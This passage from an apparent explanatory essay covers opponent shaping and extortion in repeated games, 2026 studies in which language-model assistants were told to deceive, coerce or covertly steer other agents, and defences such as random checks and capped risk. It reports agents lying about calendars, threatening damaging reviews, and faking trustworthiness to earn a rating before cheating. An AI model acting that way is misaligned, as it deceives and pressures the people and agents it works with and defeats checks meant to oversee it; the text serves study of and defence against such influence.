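The researchers tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.99 each. Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.04. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, it averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Both did better than ordinary learners did against each other, but the agent doing the shaping gained more.

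Those agents could read their partner's exact strategy, but Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate it from behaviour. In their Coin Game, an agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Agents with exact knowledge took their own colour about 80% of the time and agents using estimates about 60%, while ordinary learners showed no colour preference. A better model of the partner thus made shaping more effective, which in this game helped both agents.

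LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong when the partner is also trying to shape the agent, since each then expects the other to adapt without adapting itself.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that exploit a partner's ability to learn. In their game, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. One extortionate strategy looks only at the previous round:

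| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, the extorter's long-run average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does. If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the partner averages 1.91. If the partner always defects, both eventually get 1 per round. A partner that only tries to maximise its own score will therefore learn to cooperate fully, which also gives the extorter its best result.

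A partner that thinks the extorter might change can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by 0.91 per round and the extorter's by 2.73. If it refuses for ten rounds and the extorter then agrees to cooperate fully, the partner gains 1.09 per round compared with giving in, and recovers its losses after nine rounds of cooperation. But if the extorter will never change, refusing achieves nothing, and a partner with an accurate model of it should give in. An extorter therefore benefits from appearing immovable.

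People seem to respond in a similar way. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long and the players knew they faced a computer. One plausible reason is that people saw no point in punishing a program that wouldn't respond.

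An agent can also protect itself from extortion by keeping its strategy fixed. Tit-for-tat gives both players equal scores in the long run, so an extorter that adapts to it does best by cooperating. *Outlearning extortioners* likewise argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. But if tit-for-tat meets the extorter in the table and neither changes strategy, both end up with a score of 1. Weis and colleagues found that adapting agents are open to extortion but can also push each other towards cooperation.

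### Deception between language-model agents

Two 2026 studies tested how language-model agents influence each other in more realistic settings. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of assistants schedule a meeting for two managers. Each assistant could see only its own manager's calendar. Each manager's preferred time clashed with a booking in the other's calendar, but one slot was always acceptable to both.

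The researchers told one assistant, the influencer, to negotiate fairly or to get its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. The persuasive and deceptive assistants had the same goal, but only the deceptive one was allowed to make false statements. The coercive assistant could file a damaging review of the other manager or a misconduct report against the other assistant. The influencer scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for any other suitable slot, and 0 for an unsuitable slot or no meeting.

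| Instruction | Got its preferred slot | No meeting agreed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Assistants that used persuasion or coercion often got the preferred slot, but failed negotiations cancelled most of the gain. The coercion figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the coercive assistants were not allowed to compromise and had only 8 messages instead of 12. With more messages, they might have reached more agreements.

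Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more easily swayed by lies than by pressure. When the other assistant was deceptive, Claude agreed to the slot that assistant wanted in 53% of negotiations, compared with 13% when it was coercive and about 1% when it was persuasive. Claude usually responded to persuasion by offering the compromise slot, which the other assistant often refused. It had no way to check a false claim about the other manager's calendar.

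In the study's other setting without a hierarchy, two research agents worked in parallel and shared a forum. One had secret instructions to draw the other away from its research direction without making anything up. This raised the rate at which the other agent changed direction by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried it on a copy of itself. Several other models had little or no measurable effect. A language model judged whether the direction had changed, so the exact size of the effect depends on its judgement. Fabrication was rare, so checking facts would not have prevented most of the influence.

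Smith and colleagues instructed agents to influence their partners and measured that influence. They did not test whether either agent had formed an accurate view of the other's traits. The results show that deception works, but not that the deceivers had identified trusting partners or faked a lasting trait.

Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, studied trust among strangers in a simplified simulation of New York. 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach destinations while 100 "Red" agents tried to steer them past billboards. No agent could see which side another was on. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers retrained ten times on records of earlier runs.

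The share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%. Even in the safest version, 70.7% visited a billboard, although Blue agents rejected over 90% of the individual suggestions to visit one. Both figures can be true because an agent that follows one bad suggestion in ten has a 72% chance of following at least one in a dozen. Sinha and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to delayed or indirect effects. The 70.7% figure also includes agents that passed a billboard for other reasons, so it overstates the effect of persuasion.

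Another version reached more destinations than the safest one. Blue agents need directions from each other, so they lose help if they reject too much advice. In later versions they followed more of each other's good suggestions while still rejecting most of the bad ones. They may have become better at recognising Red agents, but the researchers scored only where agents went and whose suggestions they followed, and didn't ask them to identify the Red agents or estimate anyone's traits.

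Manipulation is hard to recognise even afterwards. When three language models read 200 of the agents' journeys, they agreed fairly well on how purposefully an agent had travelled (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on how much it had resisted manipulation (0.20). An agent that writes a profile from such a record has much the same difficulty.

### Defences and their costs

An agent can detect a faker only in situations where a faker and an honest partner would act differently, such as the large job in the earlier example. Suppose a warm partner does a large job honestly 85% of the time and an opportunist, slightly less predictable than before, does so 5% of the time. After five small jobs, one large job done honestly would raise the probability of "warm" from 67% to 97%. But to get this evidence, the agent has to risk the large loss or rely on someone else who has taken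 that risk. An honest newcomer has no record of large jobs and may never get the chance to build one.

An agent can instead limit how much it risks on a partner. Suppose it is prepared to lose 1 point on a new partner, and from then on risks only that point plus whatever it has gained from the partner so far. However well the partner fakes being trustworthy, a single betrayal leaves the agent at most 1 point worse off than if they had never met. If each honest job gains the agent as much as it would lose from a betrayal, the stakes can double every time, and after six honest jobs the agent can risk 50 points. If each job gains only a tenth as much, this takes 42 jobs, and good partners do work below their ability until then.

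An agent can remove much of the reward for faking a trait by checking a partner's work regardless of its rating. Suppose a partner would gain 50 by cheating on a job undetected, but if caught would gain nothing and lose future work worth 150. The partner no longer benefits from cheating once the agent checks more than a quarter of such jobs at random. If a good rating lowers the rate below that, the partner can benefit by earning the rating and then cheating. Near the end of a project, the partner has little future work to lose, so the agent has to check almost everything, just when time is short. Checking also uses up some of the time that trust was supposed to save.

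A shared tool that confirmed whether a slot was free would have exposed lies about calendars, though it would have reduced the managers' privacy somewhat. It would not have helped the research agent whose partner misled it with selected true findings. Requiring agents to get approval before changing direction might have helped that agent, but it would also delay good changes.

Agents could also inspect the profiles that others keep about them. A coder could then point out that its failures came from a missing test runner, or that its operator has since replaced its model. Inspection would also partly protect agents against threats like those in the scheduling study, where one assistant could damage the other's record. But a dishonest partner would learn which behaviour raises its rating. Showing partners the recorded events, but not the ratings or what those ratings unlock, would let them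 correct mistakes while revealing less. A careful partner could still work out from the events what the agent keeping the profile pays attention to.
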